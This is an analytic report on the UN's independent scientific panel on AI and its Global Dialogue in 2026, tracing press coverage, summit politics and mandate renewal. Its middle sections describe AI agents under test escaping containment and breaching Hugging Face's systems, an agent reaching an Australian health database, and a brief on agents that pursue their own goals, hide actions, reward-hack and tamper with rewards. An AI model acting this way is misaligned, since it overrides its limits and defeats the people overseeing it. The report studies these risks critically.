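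Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her reasoning was that forty scientists from different countries and fields had to agree, and that the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Alarming claims therefore tended to drop out, leaving "the minimum we all agree on".

This is not literally true, because in a disclaimer at the front of the report the Panel describes a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. A compromise near the middle of a group will fall short of what its most worried members think but can go further than its least worried members would like, so the findings may be a minimum for Bengio but not for every member. No member used the right to record a disagreement, which suggests that nobody objected strongly, though six weeks left little time to write a dissent.

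The phrase works better for AI's capabilities, because readers can check whether a test score is out of date but not whether forty experts are privately more worried than they have written. The Panel uses almost the same words about tests in which AI agents do AI research, with the good reason that models have improved since researchers published the results. The same must be true of other figures that stop in May.

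The line was still quotable, and Ressa had a reason to want that. "Careful, hedged, evidence-based warnings are quiet by nature," she told the reporters, and quiet warnings get less attention than loud ones. The Panel Co-Chairs also published a joint message with the report. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, they wrote that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks" on a scale that worried them deeply.

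### What the headlines stressed

News organisations had the material before the press conference began at 11 a.m. in New York. The technology site Engadget published its story nearly three hours before the start, and The Express Tribune in Pakistan posted the Reuters story about half an hour before. The opening of the Reuters story closely follows Bengio's statement in the press release that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Panel's refusal to recommend policies therefore did not prevent a headline about catastrophe on the first day. The Reuters story also reported that the complexity of AI's tasks doubles every four to seven months, without mentioning that the finding applies to certain software tasks.

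Most other outlets stressed speed. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, published *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026), and Engadget published *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* (Moon, 2026). Kenya's Citizen Digital ran *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. The financial newswire dpa-AFX used a headline closer to Reuters', *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026). Euronews combined control with access in *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026), which it ran in thirteen languages. Xinhua based its report on the press release.

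By 3 July, Guterres's line that we can no longer say "we did not know" had become a headline, in Baack's *„Wir können nicht mehr sagen, wir hätten von nichts gewusst“* (2026) for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. When the Dialogue opened on 6 July, he made two more remarks that news outlets picked up. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Chief Urges Global Oversight of AI* (2026), an AFP story, and CNA's *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026) both led with his joke about "vibe-coding", which means letting AI write software from loose instructions. RIA Novosti's *Генсек ООН назвал развитие ИИ экспериментом над обществом* (2026) reported that he had called the spread of AI an experiment on society without a plan or consent.

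These stories covered risk, but they were mainly about a speech. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) did connect the Dialogue with the report, as the UN must have hoped when it scheduled the two so close together. The news stories mentioned here all date from around the first week of July. Specialist sites such as Tech Policy Press were still publishing criticism in mid-July, and a law blog returned to the Dialogue in October.

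These stories show that the report reached general news outlets on several continents, and that many of them wrote about danger or loss of control. They can't replace the ratio *R*, because some of these outlets might have run a different story about AI risk that week if the report hadn't come out. They also don't show whether readers then looked anything up.

The report also had a good deal of competition for attention. Euronews's list of trending subjects on 2 July included an attack on Iran, the war in Ukraine, the football World Cup and a heatwave, but not AI. American newsrooms were preparing for the 250th anniversary of independence that weekend. Some competition even came from within the UN system, as the ITU helped announce an AI for Good Global Commission on the day of the report's launch, co-chaired by Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce. The Reuters story about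 the report ended with two paragraphs about the commission.

### Two days in Geneva

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, which took place at Palexpo, a convention centre. They drew on eight months of consultations, in which organisations and individuals sent 1,532 written submissions.

The organisers arranged the agenda under four themes. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, one theme combined human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. Human oversight, the part of that theme closest to the Panel's findings on control, shared its time with the other topics. According to a United Nations transcript, the UN's human rights office and the World Bank designed the session together. The other subjects in the General Assembly's resolution are safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, the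 social and economic effects of AI, compatibility between national rules, and open-source software and data.

Sources disagree about how many people attended. The UN counts over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, citing the UN. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, a figure from an event with the Dialogue Co-Chairs.

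The larger total may include people who registered but did not attend, or the UN may have revised its figures. The numbers of countries are easier to reconcile, because a charity or company from a country without a delegation would count towards "nearly 170 states" but not towards the 163. The UN's figures are the safest to use, since CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue Co-Chairs' summary has them too. By those figures, about five-sixths of the UN's member states sent a delegation, a strong turnout for a new meeting with no decisions to take.

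The leaders of the American companies that build many of the most capable AI models stayed away, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both gone to the New Delhi summit in February. Their absence made the Dialogue less useful for questioning the people whose decisions the Panel had described, and it left the meeting without two of the industry's best-known executives.

The AI for Good summit next door was partly a trade fair and far bigger than the Dialogue. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries at AI for Good and another UN technology forum that week. On 7 July, AFP photographed a humanoid robot running along the aisles of the exhibition, and Tech Policy Press later used the photograph to illustrate Salvaggio's article on the Panel's report. The fair provided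 pictures that the meeting of delegations lacked, but a picture of a running robot conveys little about AI risk.

### Risk or access

Guterres treated risk as a high priority. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, the four priorities in his speech were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The Panel Co-Chairs presented their findings, and more than 30 of the Panel's members were due to attend.

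The governments' own statements had a different emphasis. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, which compared the published statements, only one recurring theme could lead to commitments, which was universal access to AI technology together with the ability to govern it. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay stressed human rights, but Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention them. Safety was not a shared theme either. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules, but the statements offered very little on where governments might work to keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

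The authors were looking for common ground, which differs somewhat from counting what each country said, and a theme can recur without dominating. But the Dialogue Co-Chairs' summary is consistent with their findings. Gaps between countries and the need for capacity and infrastructure are prominent among its recurring themes. A critic at Tech Policy Press argues that the UN generally approaches AI this way, treating the technology's spread as inevitable and asking how more countries can take part, but seldom whether they should adopt it at all.

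Access to AI was the leading topic at the Dialogue, but news coverage led with risk, mostly because of Guterres and the Panel Co-Chairs. This makes the Dialogue a fragile source of recurring attention to risk. If a future Secretary-General cares less about the subject, or speaks less memorably, journalists who turn to the governments' statements will find mainly a discussion of development. Removing access from the agenda would hardly help, since it is one of the main reasons so many developing countries want the Dialogue, and without them the meeting would lose its claim to represent the world.

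The two subjects also overlap more than the speeches suggest. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as fraud through mobile-money services in East Africa. A government that asks for the means to test foreign models in its own languages is asking for both access and safety. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Bengio making a similar connection when he complains that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. Delegations that had come to talk about inequality probably found this an easier introduction to AI risk than a warning about systems that resist being shut down.

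## The loss-of-control brief and the September General Assembly, August to December 2026

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended in Geneva, the company Hugging Face disclosed that it had found an autonomous AI agent inside its systems, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the security think tank IST. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing.

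The UN's dates were unlucky. The Panel puts the agents' activity between May and July, so it had already begun when the Panel released its report, but the public did not know about it yet. If the Dialogue had taken place two weeks later, delegations would have had a real case to debate, and journalists would have had a reason to ask them about it.

The breach comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden and had an identifiable victim, but the known damage was modest. Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. Even so, one expert told Scientific American that people would come to see the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety". By 25 July the OECD's public database of AI incidents had an entry on it, *OpenAI AI Agent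 Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Some weeks later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the technical reports and described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations", an account that went viral, according to the Brussels university VUB. The story therefore drew at least two rounds of attention before the Panel published anything about it.

### The Dialogue Co-Chairs' summary

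The UN's first scheduled publication after the breach was the Dialogue Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting. The Co-Chairs released it on 8 September, nine weeks after the meeting, and CADE announced that it was "finally" out.

UNIN's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's innovation network, lists four areas in which the Dialogue Co-Chairs saw views converging. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries benefit. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place for them to cooperate.

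Loss of control is not on the list, and the breach could not have been, because it was disclosed after the discussion that the summary covers. Few people outside the UN would disagree with any of the four points, so they are hard to report as news, with the probable exception of the protection of children. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes child protection as a theme that stood out and treats the 18-page summary as a guide for whoever prepares the next Dialogue.

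The summary's readers seem to have been mostly people who follow UN digital policy professionally. It also had to compete with other UN news, since the General Assembly opened its new session the same day and its President, Khalilur Rahman, set out priorities that included AI, according to Global Issues' *‘This is not 1945’* (2026). Reporters are still at a climate conference when it passes the text that governments have fought over, but the Dialogue's summary appeared two months after the reporters had gone home.

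### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on Monday 21 September, the day before world leaders began their speeches. The Panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research on AI agents.

The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Panel Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows the system to do so. He said in the Panel's press release that researchers had long warned about this combination, and that in the summer all three conditions came together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

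The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI systems could do. The Panel was more worried about current training methods, which it found can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. One route is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. Another is reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. More capable systems can make this worse because they are better at finding loopholes and concealing their actions.

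The Panel also found that an AI failure can spread across companies and countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. Its most widely repeated finding is that stopping this incident does not prove that humans can control more capable agents. That is correct but close to a truism, since no single incident could prove it. The finding about training is more informative but easier to dispute, because its evidence comes from laboratory studies and a small number of real cases.

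The Panel reviewed how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, for instance through incident reporting, and presented these methods as options without recommending any. Publicity for the brief blurred this distinction. In the press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu said "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and the UN's own news service presented the brief as a recommendation in its headline, which is reproduced in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

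### Press coverage

Two news stories took their headlines from one sentence in the press release: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." Xinhua published *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) and The News International, a national newspaper in Pakistan, published *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), both on the day of release. Xinhua's story follows the press release closely. The UN's Economic Commission for Africa reposted the Panel's release unchanged, but a repost on a UN website should not count as press coverage, since it reaches people who already follow the UN.

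The Pakistani story opens with an account of the breach, which was more than two months old by then. The brief led at least one journalist to return to it, a small example of what an attention calendar is for.

### Speeches by world leaders

At the end of the General Debate, the six days of speeches that make up most of High-Level Week, Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. That is about two-thirds of the 194 speakers, 113 of whom were heads of state or government. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), another reprint from the UN's news service, reports that more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights.

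Leaders at the General Debate can talk about anything, so their speeches are better evidence of elite attention than the turnout in Geneva was.

The comparison with four years earlier is of limited use because September 2022 was two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Almost any count of AI speeches would have risen since then, with or without a UN panel. A better comparison would be with September 2025, after ChatGPT and before the breach, but the UN's account of Rahman's speech gives no figure for that year. AI was already a prominent subject by then. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 4 of UNGA80* describes AI governance as one of the subjects that stood out, and *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, also from Digital Watch, records Singapore asking for guardrails and Cuba for common norms as soon as possible.

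A speech may also mention AI without discussing its dangers. A leader whose only mention of AI was a sentence asking for more data centres would presumably count towards the 128. The UN's summary lists control, accountability and fair access as the main concerns, and only control is close to the subject of the brief.

### The Security Council

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and used it to call a meeting of ministers on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

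Four people briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, had reported that two Chinese companies would also speak, but Xinhua's list of briefers includes neither. Altman and Amodei had stayed away from the Dialogue in July. Eleven weeks later, after a breach involving OpenAI's agents had become public, they addressed a more prestigious UN body.

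Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman asked for common standards and for fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents. Bengio wanted a shared definition of such incidents and a shared way to report them.

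The United States accepted international dialogue on AI, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. His remarks were somewhat milder than his speech to the Council a year earlier, though the policy seems much the same.

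China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation and equal weight for development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) sums up the two positions as an American rejection of international controls and a Chinese call for shared governance. But Russia's delegate also wanted each state to decide its own controls, with any dialogue kept between governments. And the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two countries could agree on something when the UN was not running the process.

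The Council meeting gave journalists famous speakers and an open disagreement between major powers, both of which the Dialogue had lacked. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), which ran in Canada and Luxembourg, opens with the company executives and a warning that AI could slip beyond human control, and introduces Bengio and the Panel only later. The meeting did very well at getting stories about risk into general news outlets. But it was not part of the cycle that the General Assembly created in 2025, and the Council is not obliged to hold such a meeting again, although it has discussed AI during High-Level Week two years in a row.

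### Who or what drew the attention

At least four things could explain why AI risk was so prominent in late September. The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Why it fell then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | Unplanned |
| September | Company leaders and researchers warn about AI and argue over slowing its development | Their own choice |
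| Week before the speeches | Guterres calls runaway AI one of three existential threats | Guterres's choice, shortly before High-Level Week |
| 21 September | The Panel releases its brief | The Panel's choice, to reach leaders arriving in New York |
| 22 to 28 September | General Debate | Yearly date, known in advance |
| 23 September | Security Council meeting | France's choice, during High-Level Week |
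| 23 September | Australia's prime minister discloses that an OpenAI agent accessed a government health statistics database | Unplanned |

The brief cannot have caused the Council meeting, because ministers and chief executives do not arrange to appear at the UN on two days' notice. It probably had little effect on the speeches either, since most leaders arrive in New York with a text their staff have worked on for weeks, though some may have added a line about the Panel's findings. The UN publishes the statements, so anyone could count how many of the 128 mention the Panel or the breach, which would be more informative than the total.

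Even Bengio's invitation to brief the Council in 2026 is weak evidence of the Panel's influence. He also briefed the Council in September 2025, before the Panel had any members, and he would have been an obvious person to invite in 2026 if the Panel had never existed.

High-Level Week brings leaders and reporters to New York every September, which explains the audience better than the focus on AI risk. They could have spent the week on other things, and according to the UN, the word that stood out most in the speeches was "peace". The breach explains more of that focus, because it gave the Council meeting a victim and a company to question, both of them present. The warnings from company leaders may have mattered nearly as much, because they turned a story about one failure into an argument over whether the whole industry should slow down. But the breach may have prompted some of these warnings,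 so their effects are hard to separate.

The ratio *R* from the first section would not solve the problem, because it requires a quiet baseline and there was hardly a quiet week that summer. The Panel's report, the Dialogue and the disclosure all came in July. In August people were still investigating and retelling the breach, and by September the executives were arguing. June is the nearest plausible baseline, but a rise between June and September could simply reflect three more months of AI progress. The Australian disclosure would also inflate any count for 23 September, much as the invented hospital accident did in the earlier example.

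A deeper difficulty is that the Panel released the brief when attention was already high, having chosen its subject because of the breach and its date because of High-Level Week. The brief could therefore seem to have drawn attention that would have been there without it. The IPCC's main releases are easier to judge in this respect, because it announces the dates well ahead and cannot know whether there will be fires or a war that week.

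For the same reason, the September brief was not really a test of an attention calendar. The resolution sets no dates for briefs, and nobody could have planned for this one a year in advance. The Panel was responding to an unscheduled event and timed the brief to a date that everyone already knew. The Panel can safely take credit for the stories that the brief prompted on 21 September, but it probably contributed little to the rest of that week's coverage. The breach and High-Level Week would very likely have produced a good deal of coverage without the brief.

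### A second brief, with no incident behind it

The Panel's second brief dealt with what countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed it on 20 November. The Panel found that countries can develop AI capacity without building the most advanced models, and that tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. Besides computing power, a country needs expertise, relevant data and institutions that can evaluate and govern AI. The brief gives examples from different regions, including national training programmes and shared computing.

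The brief also repeats the July report's point that safety protections are easier to get around in some languages with little training data. A newspaper could have used this, but it is easy to miss in a document about development, and there had been no recent break-in to draw attention to it.

The same forty experts wrote the September and November briefs in the same format, two months apart, and only the September brief coincided with an incident. If, as seems likely, the November brief drew fewer stories, that wouldn't show that briefs get attention only when something has gone wrong, because the two also differed in other ways. The September brief was about danger, came out while more than a hundred leaders were gathering in New York, and had the novelty of being first. The November brief was mostly about development and came out in the month of the COP31 climate conference, when many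 of the reporters who cover the UN had another story to follow. Any of these differences could explain a gap in coverage, and two cases are too few to tell which did.

A brief about a serious risk, published in a month with no incidents, would be informative, as would a brief about development published just after a major incident. The Panel has published neither. Even three briefs for each of the four combinations of subject and circumstances would take three years at four briefs a year, and the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact long before then.

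### Whether briefs make the Panel fast enough

A yearly report is a poor fit for AI, where the facts change within months. The July report used figures up to May, and the most important AI incident of the summer became public fifteen days after the report's release. The UN had anticipated this problem, and its July press release described the Panel as a body "designed to move with the technology", with thematic briefs as well as regular assessments.

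The September brief appeared 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Without briefs, the Panel might have had nothing formal to say until its next annual report, which it has to present at the Dialogue on 3 May 2027, 291 days after the disclosure. The July report cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 4.6 months. At that rate, the length grows by about 40 per cent in 67 days and slightly more than fourfold in 291, so a brief that is two months late still describes roughly the systems people are using, which a report that is nine months late may not.

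The format also has a precedent in the Key Updates published between yearly editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The second, in November 2025, reviewed changes in how developers manage risk since that January's edition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the public among its intended readers, alongside policymakers and researchers.

Sixty-seven days is still far too slow to break news. By 21 September a podcaster had already reached a large audience with the same material. At that point the Panel can offer a second look by people with no product to sell, and a reason to write about the subject again. A second look may even do more to keep a risk in public view two months later than two days later, when everyone is covering the story anyway.

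The Panel's speed also depends on information from others, because it has no power to inspect a company's systems. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the incident, OpenAI published its own account and METR investigated. If a company kept the next incident quiet, the Panel might have nothing to report, even if it could produce a brief within a week.

Faster work gets less checking, and the Panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version", saying it will post updated versions at the same link. The Panel is open about this, but the version journalists quoted may differ from the one a government consults a year later. The brief was not developed over years or agreed by governments, as an IPCC summary is, so its authority depends on the reputations of the Panel's members and the quality of the argument.

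Critics challenged the argument within about two weeks. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the Panel's choice of incident and to its treatment of a familiar failure of security and oversight as a new kind of machine danger. They argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do, since companies gave it a fixed goal and weak constraints, and it took the shortcuts that were left. They would rather hold the companies legally liable, which does not require accepting a disputed story about catastrophe. They also complain that the Panel is opaque.

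Their best point is about language. The Panel explains that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it then compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology, and writes that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the group's benefit. A reader who skips the disclaimer will come away thinking the machines have loyalties.

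The rest of the criticism is less convincing. The same disclaimer attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment, so the brief does not leave out the companies. The Panel also discusses civil liability and points out how hard it can be to prove causation or to cover losses too large for one firm. A company can be liable for a system that learned dangerous habits in training, and the case for liability is stronger if the habits are real and the developer knew about them.

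More time would probably have fixed the wording but not the main disagreement, because Tucker and colleagues would still have wanted a different case and a different remedy. The Panel may therefore risk more of its authority by choosing a subject than by writing quickly. An annual report has to cover opportunities as well as risks, but a brief covers one subject, and each choice shows what the Panel considers urgent. India had already asked in June that risks not become the Panel's sole focus. A brief on capacity-building soon after one on loss of control looks like a sensible way to keep the support of such governments. But if the Panel keeps alternating, only about half its briefs will draw attention to risk.

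Bengio's two roles add to the problem. Speaking at the Security Council two days after the Panel declined to recommend anything, Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so this broke no rule. But news stories introduced him as co-chair of the Panel, and a government that already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI has little reason to separate his opinion from the Panel's findings.

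## The dates set for 2027 and what could stop the cycle

The Panel chose the date of its September brief, but it has to present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, and they may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

### The timetable

The July 2026 report was preliminary. Bengio said at the General Assembly's June briefing that the first full annual report would follow in 2027, according to the UN transcript. Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, expects that report to inform the May Dialogue. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from the UN information centre UNRIC.

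| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 May 2027 | First full annual report | Expected (the Panel chooses the publication date) |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, New York | Fixed |
| After 4 May 2027 | Summary by the Dialogue Co-Chairs | Expected (required, but with no deadline) |
| Before the review | Consultations on "common understandings" | Expected (required, but with no dates) |
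| During 2027 | Updates to the General Assembly by the Panel Co-Chairs | Undecided (two at most) |
| During 2027 | Thematic briefs | Undecided |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Expected |
| 2028 | Third Dialogue, Geneva | Undecided (only the city follows from the resolution) |
| 11 February 2029 | End of Panel members' terms | Fixed |

In 2026 the Panel published its report five days before the Dialogue. The same gap in 2027 would put the release on Wednesday 28 April, and delegations would again have only two full working days to read it. The Panel has had far longer to write this time, so it could publish earlier.

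The Dialogue opens on World Press Freedom Day, when many newspapers write about threats to journalists. This could help the Panel, since Co-Chair Maria Ressa can speak about both press freedom and AI. But she would probably get more questions about disinformation than about loss of control over AI.

The UN's description of the review date is confusing. The United Nations FAQ describes the second Dialogue as "coinciding" with the review at the General Assembly's 82nd session, but that session does not open until September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives September for the review, which is consistent with the session's opening date. If the review were held during High-Level Week, leaders and reporters would be nearby, but they would also have many other subjects to discuss.

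The briefs are harder to predict. Ressa told reporters in July that members had talked about a separate brief on children, according to a United Nations transcript. The Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue listed child protection among the areas where views were converging. Newspapers anywhere could report on such a brief without first explaining how AI agents work.

### A text for governments to agree on

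The UN General Assembly resolution requires the 2027 Dialogue Co-Chairs, unlike their predecessors, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the September review.

The President of the General Assembly appointed the two ambassadors to co-chair the Dialogue on 16 October 2026. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) names them as Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis. South Korea has hosted one of the international AI summits and wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a Caribbean state with around 50,000 people. The newspaper treated the appointment as national news and barely mentioned AI's dangers, so the story would count as coverage of the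 UN but not of AI risk.

The resolution does not define "common understanding", so the result could be anything from a list of headings to several pages of agreed policy. Under the UN General Assembly draft of July 2025, the diplomats in charge of the review would have negotiated the text themselves. Now the Dialogue Co-Chairs will send the text to a separate process, so a government that dislikes it can let it pass in the summer and then ignore it in September.

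Even so, the task could create some of the conflict that the Dialogue lacked in Geneva. The first Co-Chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". If the new Co-Chairs work by consensus, as the word "agree" suggests, a single government could hold up the text. The United States would then have something to block, and a public American objection to a particular sentence would be easier to report than another general rejection of global governance.

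The September deadline is less helpful. On the last night of a COP, ministers, negotiators and reporters are all in the same place. The consultations on AI, by contrast, could go on for months in New York and finish long after the reporters who came for the Dialogue had left. The first Dialogue Co-Chairs took 63 days to publish their summary. At that pace the next summary would appear on 6 July, leaving eight weeks before September for any consultations that depended on it. Governments would also lose little by failing to agree, because no money or binding commitment depends on the text.

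The Dialogue Co-Chairs could help by publishing a draft before 3 May with the disputed phrases marked. Reporters could then ask ministers in New York which wording they objected to and why. The resolution does not require this, and some diplomats would dislike it because governments find it harder to compromise on a position they have defended in public.

A more ambitious text would give governments more to disagree about. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a "Roadmap", a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate and put into practice. It would include a shared way to evaluate the most capable AI models. But the Center has also warned that including every country makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

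Five coalitions of civil society groups want red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments would prohibit or suspend. Their list, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), includes biometric mass surveillance, social scoring that leads to harmful treatment, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats. It also includes systems that enable lethal force, which would largely fall outside the Dialogue's non-military mandate. The four areas of convergence in the Co-Chairs' summary of the first Dialogue include no red lines.

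A proposed ban makes a good news story because each government has to support or oppose it. But the proposals that could pass in New York are mostly ones that nobody opposes. Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is one of them, so it might cause little argument. A ban on mass surveillance would be much more contentious and would probably fail.

The most likely result is a short text about capacity, human rights and cooperation, similar to what the Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue have already written. Diplomats could build on such a text, but it would give journalists very little to report.

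### What happens if nobody renews the mandate

The last paragraph of the UN General Assembly resolution provides that the continuation of the Panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the review, which allows a decision but does not require one. The resolution sets no end date for the Panel or the annual Dialogue, so on the plainest reading, both continue if the General Assembly does nothing. The UN seems to take the same view of the Panel, which it calls a "standing" mechanism.

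The drafters did not write that the mandate ends in 2027 unless the Assembly renews it, though they easily could have. Between July and August 2025, they softened the clause about common understandings but left the one about continuation almost unchanged. An opponent could still argue that both bodies need a positive decision to continue, because a clause about continuation would be pointless if continuation were automatic. The Center on International Cooperation's November article slightly supports this reading by discussing what the Dialogue might become "beyond its current mandate".

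Governments could renew both bodies with one sentence in the review's final text. If renewal went to a vote, the United States could not block it alone, since no country has a veto in the General Assembly. Support for the Panel may be wide but not very strong, since 72 countries did not vote on its members in February 2026. If renewal received fewer than the 117 votes cast for the members, that would suggest support was weakening.

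Amendment is riskier because it would let governments renegotiate what they agreed in 2025. They could make the cycle easier to notice by fixing a publication date for the report or letting other countries host the Dialogue. They could also bring back the plenary of member states or demand approval of the Panel's conclusions, which would make the reports slower and probably blander.

On the day they adopted the resolution, governments indicated what they might ask for. According to the UN account of that meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the group's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up on capacity-building or meaningful participation. The European Union emphasised the Panel's scientific independence. A compromise in 2027 might therefore keep the Panel independent but ask it to do more on development, which would leave less room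 in its reports for the risks that interest newspapers most.

If governments fail to agree on anything, the present terms will probably stay in force. Geneva is next in the rotation, but someone still has to choose a date and an event for 2028, and the President of the General Assembly has to appoint two more Dialogue Co-Chairs. The President and UN staff could probably do all this without a new resolution, unless an influential government tried to stop them.

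The members' terms end in February 2029, which is a harder limit. The resolution does not mention reappointment, so the UN may have to run another open call and hold another vote. Last time, this took 140 days from the opening of the call to the appointments. If it takes as long again, the UN would have to open the next call by about 25 September 2028 to avoid a gap. Heads of state are due to review the Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact, at about the same time. A failure to agree in 2027 would therefore be more likely to leave the Panel working with uncertain support for another year than to close it.

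### Money and staff

The resolution sets no budget for the Panel, and the UN's FAQ does not give the cost or staff size of the Panel's secretariat. The closest available figures are for the UN's digital office, which coordinates the secretariat, and they date from eight months before the General Assembly created the Panel.

The UN's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) records that the Secretary-General asked for $2.7 million for this office in 2025 and $3.4 million for 2026. The money would have paid for sixteen posts, including six that donors were already funding. The UN's advisory committee on budgets supported moving those six to the regular budget but advised against creating the ten new ones for the time being. At the end of November 2024, the office's predecessor had nine people, three of them in junior posts.

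These sums were meant to cover all of the office's work on digital technology, so the Panel's share can only be a fraction. Even with staff from other UN agencies, the Panel seems to depend on a small group of people who also have other duties.

When Guterres announced the panel's proposed members in February 2026, a South African reporter quoted the resolution's phrase "within existing resources" and told him, "there are no resources". The reporter also mentioned fears that the UN would run out of money in July. *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* records Guterres's answer that a purpose of global interest would attract funding. He also expected governments to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules.

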